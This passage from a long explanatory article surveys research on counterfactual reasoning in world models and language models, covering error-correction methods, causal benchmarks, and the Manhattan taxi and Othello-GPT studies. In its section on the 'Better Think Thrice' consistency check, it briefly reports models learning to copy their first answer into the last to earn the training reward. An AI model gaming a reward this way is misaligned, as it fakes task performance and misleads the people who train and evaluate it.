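Here μ is the model's prediction, *a* is the action taken and *a′* is the alternative.

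Suppose the model predicts that the boat will land 2 metres downstream if it steers left and 4 metres downstream if it steers right. It steers left and lands 5 metres downstream, 3 metres farther than predicted. Adding those 3 metres to the prediction for steering right gives an estimate of 7 metres, where the uncorrected model would still predict 4. This calculation doesn't require working out the current. The extra 3 metres play the same part as the good soil in the fertiliser example.

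The small terms at the end exist because steering takes the boat into different water. Suppose the current gets faster towards the right, by 0.1 metres per second for every metre, and the boat moves sideways at 1 metre per second whether it steers left or right. After one second, the boat that went right has drifted 10 centimetres further than the boat that went left. After two seconds, the difference is 40 centimetres. Doubling the time quadruples this error but only roughly doubles the drift, so the error is small compared with the drift when the steps are short enough. Balestriero and colleagues proved that no other method with the same information can guarantee an error that shrinks faster for every system of this kind.

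Control engineers have long reused errors in similar ways, for instance by feeding the error from one run of a repetitive task into the next. The new work explains when reusing errors is justified for models that learn from images, and how far it can be trusted.

### Results in simulation

Checking a counterfactual requires knowing what would have happened. Balestriero and colleagues therefore used simulators, which can rerun the same disturbance with a different action. They kept these reruns out of the training data.

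They scored predictions by R², the share of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 100%, always guessing the average scores 0%, and anything worse is negative. The four main simulators were a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm reaching for a point, and a glass of liquid in motion. A fifth simulated an underwater vehicle, and its figures below come from training on sixteen times more data.

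| Prediction method | Four simulators | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the observed outcome | 7–44% | 2–3% |
| Trained world model alone | 38–46% | 46–47% |
| Perfect simulator that does not see the outcome | 49–51% | 52% |
| Trained world model with the correction | 86–96% | 90–94% |

The perfect simulator had the exact physics and the full starting state, but it had to average over the possible disturbances. A learned model that had seen one outcome did far better. But that outcome had to come from the event in question. When the researchers substituted one from a different disturbance, scores on the four main simulators fell to between −15% and 6%.

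The size of the improvement depends partly on the design of the test. The researchers set the disturbances to cause about half of the variation, which left the correction a lot to recover. A boat in calmer water would gain less. The method also relies heavily on a well-trained model. With the same amount of data as the other simulators, the underwater vehicle's corrected score was only 71–74%.

The scores in the table also depend on a component that the researchers trained on labelled images to convert the encoder's numbers into physical quantities such as joint angles. Without it, the correction still reached 73–94% on the four main simulators, but only 66–72% on the underwater vehicle, even with the extra data.

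Better counterfactuals also led to better choices in hindsight. In one test, a planner was given the outcome of one action and had to pick the action that would have reached a goal under the same disturbance. It succeeded in 35–69% of events with the correction and 9–25% without it. The perfect simulator that was not given the outcome succeeded in 14–23%.

Learning from one event helped the planner with later steps only if the disturbance lasted. With a constant fault over three steps, the correction raised success rates from 4–25% to 11–51%. The correction made little difference when each step brought a new disturbance, and it lowered success rates by 4 to 15 percentage points when there was no disturbance.

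### When the forces do not simply add

The correction works only when the disturbance adds its own push, but a worn motor multiplies the command. Suppose motors of a certain type deliver 75% of the commanded movement on average, but this one delivers 50%. A command to go 10 metres forward moves the boat 5 metres instead of the predicted 7.5. If the command had been to go 10 metres backward, the boat would have moved −5 metres. The model predicts −7.5 and the correction changes that to −10, which doubles the error. A shorter step would not help. In the simulated robot hand, predictions under this kind of fault scored about −12% with the correction and 41–42% without it.

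Collisions cause a similar problem. When a robot tries to push a block, a slight disturbance can determine whether the robot touches it. Even with exact averages from the simulator, the correction scored between −44% and 6% on the block's motion, while the averages alone scored 20–39%.

The choice of measurement matters too. The cosine of a vehicle's pitch is the same whether its nose points up or down by a given angle, so it can hide which way the disturbance pushed. Pixels are also unsuitable, because adding the difference between two pictures of a boat to a third picture leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat instead of moving the boat.

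Second-order terms generally have more time to build up over long steps, but what counts as a short step depends on the system. With the robot hand, the correction became more accurate as the step lengthened from 0.04 to 0.32 seconds, because the motors settle at the position they are sent to.

For the boat, the correction's accuracy depended mainly on how much the current differed between the places the two headings led to. Balestriero and colleagues compared the correction, using exact averages, with the best prediction that ignores the outcome. The correction's squared error was close to zero when the eddies were at least a thousand boat lengths across, and about half that of the best prediction when they were smallest, at little more than a boat length across. Changes in the current over time hardly mattered, because the boat meets the current at the same moments on either heading.

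The training records can also mislead. If a skipper feels the current and steers against it, but the model has no information about the current, the current is a confounder, and the model will attribute some of the current's effect to the steering.

Before relying on the correction, an engineer would want to know that the action and the disturbance hardly interact, but ordinary records cannot establish this. If large commands produce more scattered results than small ones, something may be scaling the commands, but there may also be no such sign. In the river whose strong and weak sides swap, the records show nothing unusual, and the correction gives the wrong jetty every time. An accident investigator therefore needs other evidence, such as knowledge of how the disturbance acts, a reliable simulator, or trials of both actions while the same disturbance lasts.

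### Telling a good action from a lucky one

Reinforcement learning trains a system by making actions more likely when high rewards follow them. Luck interferes with this, because a poor action sometimes earns a high reward. A common remedy is to compare each attempt with others from the same starting point, but luck differs from one attempt to the next. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) instead compare each attempt with counterfactual attempts that have the same luck.

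Suppose jumping is worth 2 points more than standing still, and luck adds or subtracts up to 10 points. A single jump may then score 20 or more points higher than a single stand, or it may score lower. If both have the same luck, the jump scores exactly 2 points more.

The researchers tested the method on the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, in which a dinosaur must jump over or duck under obstacles that appear at random. They trained a diffusion model, which generates images from random noise, to predict the game. To imagine the dinosaur jumping instead of standing, they worked out which noise would have produced the observed image and reused that noise with the jump action.

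Balestriero and colleagues showed that this procedure is unreliable for individual events. Kim and colleagues proved that training can tolerate the problem, because it depends on the average effect of an action, which is the same under every mechanism that fits the data. Choosing the wrong mechanism can make training noisier, but it does not push it in the wrong direction on average, provided that the counterfactuals are exact for the chosen mechanism. An inquiry into a single accident involves no such averaging, so the choice of mechanism can determine who gets the blame.

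Over fifteen training runs, systems trained with the counterfactual model hit an average of 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for systems trained with an ordinary world model. The ordinary model's results varied by 14.1 percentage points from run to run, compared with 1.2 for the counterfactual model. A few very bad runs probably explain much of the difference in the averages, so the clearer benefit is consistency.

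As with the boat, the method works best when actions and luck interact little. For groups of four attempts with exact counterfactuals, Kim and colleagues guarantee that it produces less noise than independent attempts if luck causes at least about 3.8 times as much variation as the interaction does.

### Is prediction from data enough?

LeCun and Pearl both argue that current AI systems need more than prediction from ever more data, though they disagree about what is missing. In a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported in April, LeCun said that almost none of the AI systems then acting as agents could predict the outcomes of their actions, and that this might be dangerous. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that learn world models from sensory input such as video.

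He has a commercial interest in the matter. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, his company AMI is building such models and has reportedly raised $1 billion. His claim about agents was also a judgment on the systems of early 2026, and theorists have proved that sufficiently capable agents must contain some model of their environment. The proof in his own paper applies equally to models that learn from video. They can learn what each action does on average and still be unable to determine what an action would have done in one particular current.

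In a January interview, summarised on the page for Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), Pearl argued that more data and computing power would not get language models past the limits of the causal hierarchy. A social media post quoted in New Savanna's *scaling wont get you to agi* (2026) gives his hospital example of where causal knowledge comes from. The language model receives the interpretations of doctors who already understand how the disease and the treatment work, and never the raw data on treatments.

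Yet Pearl had told Amstat News (2023) that the hierarchy's restrictions no longer applied to AI programs. The two positions are compatible if language models get their causal knowledge from conclusions people have already reached. A model can repeat a doctor's correct conclusion about a treatment without being able to derive it from the hospital's records.

Other researchers see more value in borrowed knowledge. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) notes that scientific writing contains many statements about interventions, for example that holding one variable fixed removes a misleading correlation between two others. Language models learn the patterns in these statements, which match real causes because the writers understood those causes. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), agents that had only imitated an expert's experiments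 could then experiment correctly on causal structures that were new to them.

Many AI systems also learn from their own actions, which is why Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning on the level of intervention. In *Why LLMs Can't See Cause*, Yanjiang (2026) describes a preprint from a team led by Sonali Parbhoo of Imperial College London. The team concludes that passive data cannot settle what causes what, but that an agent choosing its own interventions can find out.

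These replies answer a good part of the objection. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what can be concluded from data without assumptions, but a language model trained on physics textbooks has many assumptions to draw on. One may be that a current pushes a boat whichever way it is heading, which is roughly the assumption the correction requires.

Acting teaches a system what its actions do in general, but to find out what a different action would have done in one particular event, it would have to restore the same circumstances and try again. Software developers can sometimes do this by restoring a saved copy of a computer and running the other command, or by replaying a simulation with the same random numbers. The pilot of a boat cannot get the same current back and has to rely on an assumption about how the current behaves.

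## What-if questions put to language models

Someone who puts a what-if question in words can avoid the boat pilot's difficulty by stating the rules, so that the answer follows from the question. When a question leaves the rules out, as many do, a language model has to rely on facts about the world from its training, or describe a plausible course of events if nobody knows the right answer. Researchers have tested models on all three kinds of question, and the results range from no better than guessing to nearly perfect.

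### Chains of invented events

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,200 yes-or-no questions about events with made-up names such as "Kelp" and "Ziklo", so that models cannot answer from memory. A shortened version might say that Kelp causes Ziklo, Ziklo causes Blent, and Blent causes Torv. Would Torv occur without Kelp? The answer is no, because without Kelp there is no Ziklo, and therefore no Blent and no Torv. The real questions involve five to nine events. In some, two events must occur together to cause a third, or the question changes two events at once.

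Half of the correct answers are yes, so guessing gives 50%. The conference paper is from 2026, but the researchers released a first version in February 2025 and tested models from 2024 or earlier. Most models did little better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 52.8% and DeepSeek-V3 51.9%. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 68.0%.

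GPT-4o improved to 75.8% with an existing prompting method that has a model write out the causal graph and classify the question before answering. Chen and colleagues found that 86% of the errors models made with this method occurred in applying the causal rules, after the model had correctly identified which events cause which.

The researchers' method, CoIn, makes a model apply the rules in a fixed order. The model lists the rules and known facts, infers what else must have been true, sets the changed event to its new value, works forward one event at a time, and checks each result against its rule. The middle three steps are Pearl's abduction, action and prediction. CoIn raised GPT-4o's score to 89.4% and DeepSeek-V3's to 91.8%, but GPT-3.5's only to 58.9%. The better models of 2024 could evidently answer most of these questions if someone laid out the steps.

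Scores for newer models conflict. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, report accuracies of 77% to 86% for six models, including 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, report 51.9% for GPT-5.5, and 50.3% when it could reason before answering. They used what they call a one-word prompt, which may contribute to the difference, but neither paper explains it.

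GPT-5.5 can probably follow a chain of six events, and the wording of the questions may be part of the problem. The statement "Kelp causes Ziklo" does not rule out other causes of Ziklo, so a model that takes it literally may disagree with the answer key. A model that gives the same answer to every question, for whatever reason, will score 50%.

The higher scores are hard to interpret too. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on questions from a different causal test, using surface features such as the question's length and whether it contained words like "not". This classifier cannot trace a chain of causes, yet it scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so a language model's score of 84% is weak evidence that the model traces the chain.

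### A number the model cannot see

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to questions like these in *Executable Counterfactuals*. If a question states everything that matters, a model can answer it by changing the event and working forward, without inferring anything from what happened. That makes it an intervention question in counterfactual wording. To test this kind of inference (abduction) as well, they use short computer programs that contain a number the model never sees.

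In one of their programs, the computer draws a whole number *r* between 2 and 8. If the input *x* is 15 or less, the program returns *r* − *x*. If *x* is larger, it returns *x* + *r* when *r* is below 5, and *r* × *x* otherwise. Suppose a run with *x* = 20 returned 23. What would the same run have returned with *x* = 10? Only *r* = 3 gives 23, so the answer is 3 − 10 = −7. Running the program again with *x* = 10 could give any whole number from −8 to −2, because the computer would draw a new *r*.

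The researchers can turn this into an intervention question by revealing *r*. Models such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, were 25–40% less accurate when they had to infer *r*. Sometimes several values of *r* fit the observed result, so a fully correct answer has to list every possible outcome. By this standard, o4-mini solved 76% of the simplest problems, while GPT-4o solved 26%. o4-mini's score fell to 42% on problems with three hidden numbers.

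Models often went wrong at the abduction step. Some assumed a convenient value for *r*, and others got lost in unnecessary cases. Vashishtha and colleagues also count trying every value of *r* as a failure, which seems harsh when *r* has only seven possible values.

Small models could partly learn the skill. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters at first solved 14% of the simplest problems. Training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions raised this to 59%, but it still solved only 2% of problems with a kind of loop that was missing from its training. Rewarding it for correct answers instead raised the two scores to 68% and 8%. The rewarded model also got better at word problems with a hidden quantity, such as an undisclosed service fee, while the model trained by imitation did not. The rewarded model had apparently learned something more general than how the training problems looked,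 though it still did poorly on the unfamiliar kind of loop.

Another way to find where a model's reasoning fails is to grade each step separately. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into naming the variables, drawing the causal graph, identifying what the question changes, and predicting the outcome. In the paper's example, a student from a low-income family has no tutoring, studies 5 hours a week and scores 78 in an exam. With tutoring, the student would have studied 9 hours and scored 85. A model that did not identify study time as a link between tutoring and the exam score would leave study time at 5 hours and underestimate the benefit of tutoring.

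Models scored lower on naming such links than on naming the action itself. On a set of everyday what-if questions, GPT-5 scored 87 out of 100 for the link and 92 for the action, on a measure that penalises both omissions and false alarms. On questions about running code, it scored 63 for the link and 69 for the action. Some errors therefore arise before any what-if reasoning begins, especially when the model has to extract the variables from code.

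The tutoring example also illustrates the objection about abduction. Yang and colleagues compute the new score from the student's income group and the tutoring, so every low-income student would get 85, including one who had scored 60 without help. Under Pearl's definition, the calculation should use the 78 that the student in the example actually scored, because it is evidence about that student's ability or motivation.

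The best recent models do far better than these older results suggest. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gives a language model a story, a table of data from a hidden structural causal model, and tools to analyse the data. In one story, farmers decide whether to irrigate partly based on how permeable their soil is. Permeability also affects erosion, so it is an unmeasured confounder. The tasks cover all three of Pearl's levels, and the language model should decline to answer when the data cannot determine the answer.

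On tasks graded pass or fail, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1%, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%, but its provider's safety filters blocked some tasks, and Leban and colleagues counted missing answers as failures. Each of the three runs included only about 34 of these tasks, and the score combines different kinds of causal question. Even so, near-random scores from 2024 don't reflect what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

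### Policies with surprising effects

A model's knowledge usually helps outside invented worlds, but it can also cause errors. *If Pigs Could Fly... Can LLMs Logically Reason Through Counterfactuals* (Kumaraguru, 2026) reports that capable models that did well on logic problems failed when the content contradicted real-world facts. A reasonable expectation can mislead a model in the same way, as an obvious cue sometimes does in everyday advice.

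*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested this with 40 cases in which economists and other social scientists had measured the effect of a policy or event. In one, the question was whether lateness increased, decreased or stayed about the same after daycare centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness increased, although most people would expect a fine to reduce it by making it more expensive. The usual explanation is that parents had felt a moral obligation to be on time, and the fine turned lateness into something they could buy.

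Four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6) answered every question ten times under each of five prompting strategies, for 8,000 answers in total. Overall accuracy was 79.6%, but the 14 yes-or-no questions inflate this figure. The models got 98.7% of those right, and the correct answer to at least 13 of them was no, so a program that always answered no would have scored about 93%. The other 26 questions offered the three options of the daycare example and are more informative.

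On these 26, accuracy was 68.2% when the real effect was what people would expect, 72.9% when it could plausibly have gone either way, and 69% when it was surprising, so surprising effects were no harder on average. He still calls intuitiveness the dominant factor, because accuracy varied more between cases than between models or prompts. But the statistical analysis accounts for intuitiveness separately, so that variation must come from something else about the cases. The classification is also uncertain, since the three people who checked it agreed only moderately.

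Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on the expected effects but by only 13.8 points, from 70.0% to 83.8%, on the surprising ones. He calls this a paradox and suggests that the first step of the reasoning often starts from the same wrong intuition. The paradox is milder than it sounds, because reasoning still removed almost half of the errors on the surprising cases. It removed about nine in ten of the errors on the rest, as calculated from the published averages.

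Accuracy varied much more between models than between categories. On the surprising cases with three options, GPT-5.2 scored 94.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 73.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 64.8% and GPT-4.1 43.2%, where guessing gives 33%. At least one model available in early 2026 thus handled surprising effects well overall. The daycare question was still difficult, with 39% of answers correct across all models and prompts.

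The wording of a prompt can affect the accuracy of a model's policy advice. When the prompt cited a made-up consensus among analysts that the policy had done nothing, accuracy on the three-option questions fell from 72% to 34.2%, about the level of guessing. Telling the model that it was an experienced econometrician lowered accuracy to 53.3%, largely because it then predicted no significant change too often. It is safer to ask for the likely mechanisms first and to leave out anyone's view, including one's own.

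### Questions without a single right answer

Wang and colleagues built a test called WhatIfBench from 220 open-ended questions, like what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. They collected the questions from sources such as Quora and the *What If* series by the webcomic xkcd. About half concern science and technology, most of the others concern history and society, and a few combine the two. Since the answers can reasonably differ, the researchers score the explanation instead of the conclusion.

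A model might answer that without smartphones, fewer people would have used the internet on the move, so ride-hailing services would have grown more slowly and taxi firms would have kept more customers. GPT-5.4 turns this answer into a causal graph by splitting it into claims and linking them with arrows, from less mobile internet use to slower growth in ride-hailing to taxi firms keeping more customers. It then judges whether the answer explicitly supports each arrow. The process score is the share of arrows it judges to be supported.

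GPT-5.4 also rates the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether it keeps to the premise and covers the main mechanisms. These ratings give the rubric score, which is averaged with the arrow score to give the final score. An answer with three of its four arrows accepted and an average rating of 6 would get 75 for its arrows and 60 on the rubric, for a final score of 67.5.

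GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, at 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 56.33%. The lowest score was 51.99%. Wang and colleagues also looked for recurring faults in answers that scored below 60. The most common was a causal gap, in which the answer gives a consequence without explaining how it would come about. This affected 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60–70% of the other models'. Another fault was premise drift, in which the answer reverts to real-world conditions, for example by having people without smartphones order a taxi through an app. This affected 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30–39% of the other models'.

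The judge has instructions to choose the lower rating when in doubt and to reserve the top marks for very strong answers, so GPT-5.5's score of 64.62% does not mean that it got a third of the questions wrong. No people took the test, so it is unclear whether a good historian or engineer would score 60% or 90%.

Two checks lessen the concern that scores may be biased towards GPT-5.5 because the judge, GPT-5.4, is also an OpenAI model. When Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the ranking stayed the same and GPT-5.5's score rose slightly, to 65.06%. GPT-5.4's final scores also largely agreed with those people gave a sample of answers, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.94 between one person and another.

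A more serious limitation is that the process score measures whether the text supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. GPT-5.4 must reject any link that depends on outside knowledge. An answer that spelled out an absurd mechanism connecting smartphones to the wheat harvest could therefore get full marks for process, while a sound answer that left an obvious step unstated would lose marks. The rubric score should catch the worst absurdities, but it comes from the same judge. A high WhatIfBench score does not show that a model's forecasts are right.

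The prompting methods that greatly improved results on CounterBench made little difference here. CoIn raised GPT-5.5's final score by 1.35 points, and the older method that starts from a causal graph raised it by 2.63. Newer models may already take such steps unprompted, or the methods may work best when the question states the rules.

Short stories allow a stricter check, because some facts in a story should clearly stay the same when another is changed. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues describe a professor who notices that the sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on the way to his observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to rewrite the story as if he had listened to music, it made the sky clear. The clouds should have stayed, because the music and the weather were only correlated.

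In another story, a surgeon sees a fracture on a scan and schedules an operation. When asked what would have happened had he recommended physiotherapy instead, Claude Opus 4.7 removed the fracture from the story. This makes the new decision more sensible, but Pearl's procedure changes only the decision and its consequences, so the fracture, which came before the decision, should stay. An investigator who asked a model this question about a real case would get an answer about a patient without a fracture.

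Leading models averaged 53.94% on more than 2,000 such stories. A request to rewrite a story is somewhat ambiguous, since a writer might prefer a coherent plot to a strict counterfactual. Raghavan and colleagues tried to reduce this ambiguity by asking in three ways and averaging the scores. A user who needs a strict counterfactual can say which facts must not change.

### Checking a model against itself

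All of these tests need someone to write an answer key or a set of criteria. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that needs neither, called double counterfactual consistency. The model answers a question, answers it again with something changed, and answers it a third time with the change undone. The first and last answers should be the same.

For example, a model might be asked how many pens are in three packs of four. It should say 12. If the packs held five pens, it should say 15, and once they hold four again, it should return to 12. A model that ends with 15 has failed to undo the change. The check detects this without anyone supplying the right answers, though the researchers do give the model a few worked examples to show the format.

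However, the check can miss errors. A model that answers 11, 15 and 11 passes because it is consistently wrong about the original question. A model that answers 12, 40 and 12 also passes, because the check doesn't test the middle answer, which is the counterfactual one. Lin and colleagues see the first case as an advantage, since they want to measure consistency separately from accuracy. But because of the second case, passing the check is only indirect evidence of counterfactual reasoning.

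The model can also easily cheat by copying its first answer into its last, because it normally gives all three in one response. When the researchers used the check as a reward in training, they had to stop early to keep models from learning to do this. Asking the three questions separately prevents the copying but takes more computation.

The main practical use is to reject inconsistent responses and ask again until the first and last answers agree, which took about four attempts on average. Lin and colleagues report that this can improve accuracy. They tested it on math and code problems with small open models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. It would help little with the smartphone question, where two answers can differ without either being wrong.

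### Are language models causal parrots?

In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues reported that language models scored high on causal tasks, including 92% on counterfactual questions. The same year, Zečević and colleagues argued that language models are "causal parrots", which recite causal knowledge from their training text without reasoning causally. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other. As He notes, Kıcıman and colleagues used commonsense and synthetic scenarios, and a model may be able to answer a commonsense question from memory.

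CLadder, a program released the same year, generates new causal questions with probabilities in them, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. With time to reason, GPT-5.5 gets 94.7% of them right. But Clarke and colleagues found in October 2026 that a model can instead learn patterns in the generated questions. For many questions about average effects, comparing the first two probabilities is enough to find the answer. For one type of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording is positive or negative. Their random forest scored 87% using such surface features.

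They also removed information that the calculation requires. Without the causal graph, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Removing some or all of the probabilities instead made the answer impossible to calculate, yet the models still scored 11 to 21 points above guessing. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned shortcuts from published CLadder questions.

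This is convincing for CLadder as a whole, but less so for its counterfactual questions. On those that ask what would have happened under fixed rules, the random forest scored 48.6%, no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 scored 70.1% when it answered at once and 94.0% when it could reason first. The known shortcuts cannot explain GPT-5.5's scores. The model may have found subtler ones, but its large gain from reasoning suggests that it works out at least some of the answers.

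He offers another argument against the parrot view. If models only repeated their training data, they should do best on the most cited policy studies, but citation counts had no detectable relation to accuracy. The argument is not very strong, because there were only 40 cases and all of them were prominent enough to be in the training data. The programs with a hidden number are better evidence. o4-mini could not have learned from its training data which number the computer drew in a particular run, but it still solved about three-quarters of the simplest problems.

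A model that only repeated its training text could not have done that. But the shortcuts in CLadder show that a model can easily score well without causal reasoning, and newer tests that generate their questions automatically, such as CausalDS, may also have shortcuts. Clarke and colleagues recommend either keeping the question generator private or always comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the same data. A developer can also ask each question twice, with and without revealing the hidden factor. If the model succeeds only when the factor is revealed, it can predict the effect of a change but cannot yet be trusted to explain what would have happened in a particular case.

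## Directions without an accurate map: what a model's success shows about its picture of the world

It is often hard to tell whether a language model reached a correct answer by causal reasoning or by a shortcut. Street directions are easier to check, because researchers can compare what a model has learned with the real map. Someone who knows the streets of Manhattan can plan a route and find another when a road is closed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes alone and then tested whether they had learned the streets.

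### Routes through Manhattan

The researchers used taxi records and a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each route was a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained three transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the next direction. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and one from random walks around the city.

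All three networks did well by the usual measures. They gave valid routes between new pairs of places 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. Almost every turn was legal. Probes could also identify the current intersection from the networks' internal activity in 91% to 99% of cases.

Legal turns are weak evidence that a model has a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A move is legal unless the column is full, so a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

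To look further ahead, the researchers devised two tests. The same-place test uses two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A driver has the same options after either route, so the network should accept the same continuations. The researchers drew 30 continuations from the network after one route. To pass, the network had to give every turn in all 30 a probability of at least 1% after the other route.

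The different-place test uses two situations. The researchers listed short series of turns that are possible in the first but not in the second, and counted how many of them the network recognized as possible only in the first.

They also forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination.

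| Training routes | Same-place test | Different-place test | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of detour per step | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data had about 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly one route in three would include at least one detour. The first network's share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to ruin the rest of the directions. Its training data contained only ideal routes, so it had no examples of recovering from a mistake.

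The random-walk network also had far more routes to learn from, 91 million compared with 2.9 million for the first network. But the traffic network had 31 million and did no better than the first, so the variety of routes probably mattered more than the number.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map that the random-walk network's directions implied. They kept the intersections in their real positions and used real streets wherever possible, adding an imaginary street only when a route could not otherwise continue. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. Random errors alone would not explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

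However, this map came from the network that handled detours best, giving 97% valid routes even when half of its choices were open to replacement. When the researchers asked for routes between places anywhere in Manhattan, which differed from the trips in training, about 20% of the network's answers were invalid. The drawing is good evidence that the network had no consistent map, but it doesn't reliably show how often the network would get a driver lost.

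### People's maps are distorted too

Psychologists have found similar faults in people's mental maps. Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations*, asked people for the direction from San Diego to Reno. People tended to say northeast, presumably because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is northwest of San Diego. Moar and Bower (1983), in *Inconsistency in Spatial Knowledge*, asked residents of Cambridge, England, about the angles between familiar streets. Their answers were biased towards right angles, so the angles they gave for a triangle of streets added up to more than 180 degrees, which is impossible on a flat map.

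People can even learn their way around a place that could not physically exist. In *Wormholes in Virtual Space* (2017), William Warren and colleagues put people in a virtual maze with hidden "wormholes" that moved them to another part of the maze and rotated them. The shortcuts people later took were inconsistent with any ordinary map. Warren and colleagues concluded that people store something more like a network of connected places, with rough local distances and angles that need not be consistent with one another.

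Knowing which places connect can be enough to get round an obstacle. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, let people explore a virtual maze freely and then asked them to find particular objects. The routes and detours they took most often were ones they had not travelled while exploring. The taxi network trained on shortest routes, by contrast, usually failed after one unexpected turn.

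People have some advantage in this comparison because they can see where they are, while the networks receive only a list of turns. Still, the human evidence suggests that engineers should worry less about whether a model's map is geometrically consistent than about whether the model can find another route when the usual one is blocked.

### Reading and editing a game board

Researchers got a more encouraging result with Othello, a game played with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Finding a legal move therefore requires information about the board that is not explicit in a list of past moves.

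*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a small transformer, Othello-GPT, trained on the move lists of 20 million random games without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

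They then trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, while probes of an untrained network misclassified roughly a quarter. The network might still have been choosing its moves without using this information.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the finding with a story. During a game of Othello, you keep hearing a caller announce legal moves, and then you find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. The caller might be using the grid, or the grid might be a by-product. You could find out by moving a seed and listening for whether the calls change.

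Li and colleagues did the equivalent inside the network by adjusting its activity until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. They left the list of moves unchanged. If the network was using this internal board, its predictions should fit the edited board.

Editing the internal board is an intervention in Pearl's sense. The move list normally determines that board, but the researchers set part of it to a value they chose, just as "do" replaces a variable's usual causes. The edit shows how the network's activity affects its output, whereas reading the board with a probe shows only that the activity correlates with the game.

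The network's predictions followed the edits. For each edited board, the researchers compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves, counting each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. The average was 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. On boards that cannot occur in a real game, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network could not have learned those boards' legal moves from examples, so it must have worked them out from the edited squares.

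Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the Othello network records discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. This let them change the network's record of a square with a single addition to its activity at each layer, with about 0.10 errors per board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

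*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the process as two steps: the network updates its board, then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game the network often computes the right moves before it has computed the complete board. They suggest that it also uses shortcuts when few squares are empty. Edits to its board still changed its moves late in the game, so it seems to use the shortcuts alongside the board.

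Vafa and colleagues also gave their two tests to Othello networks. The network trained on random games treated different routes to the same board alike 98% of the time. A network trained on championship games never did. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, the championship network completed only 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the other network. The championship network had learned from far fewer games, so the difference may reflect the amount of training data, its variety, or both. The result does show that a network trained on expert games can fail when play departs from the moves experts would make.

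### Orbits without gravity

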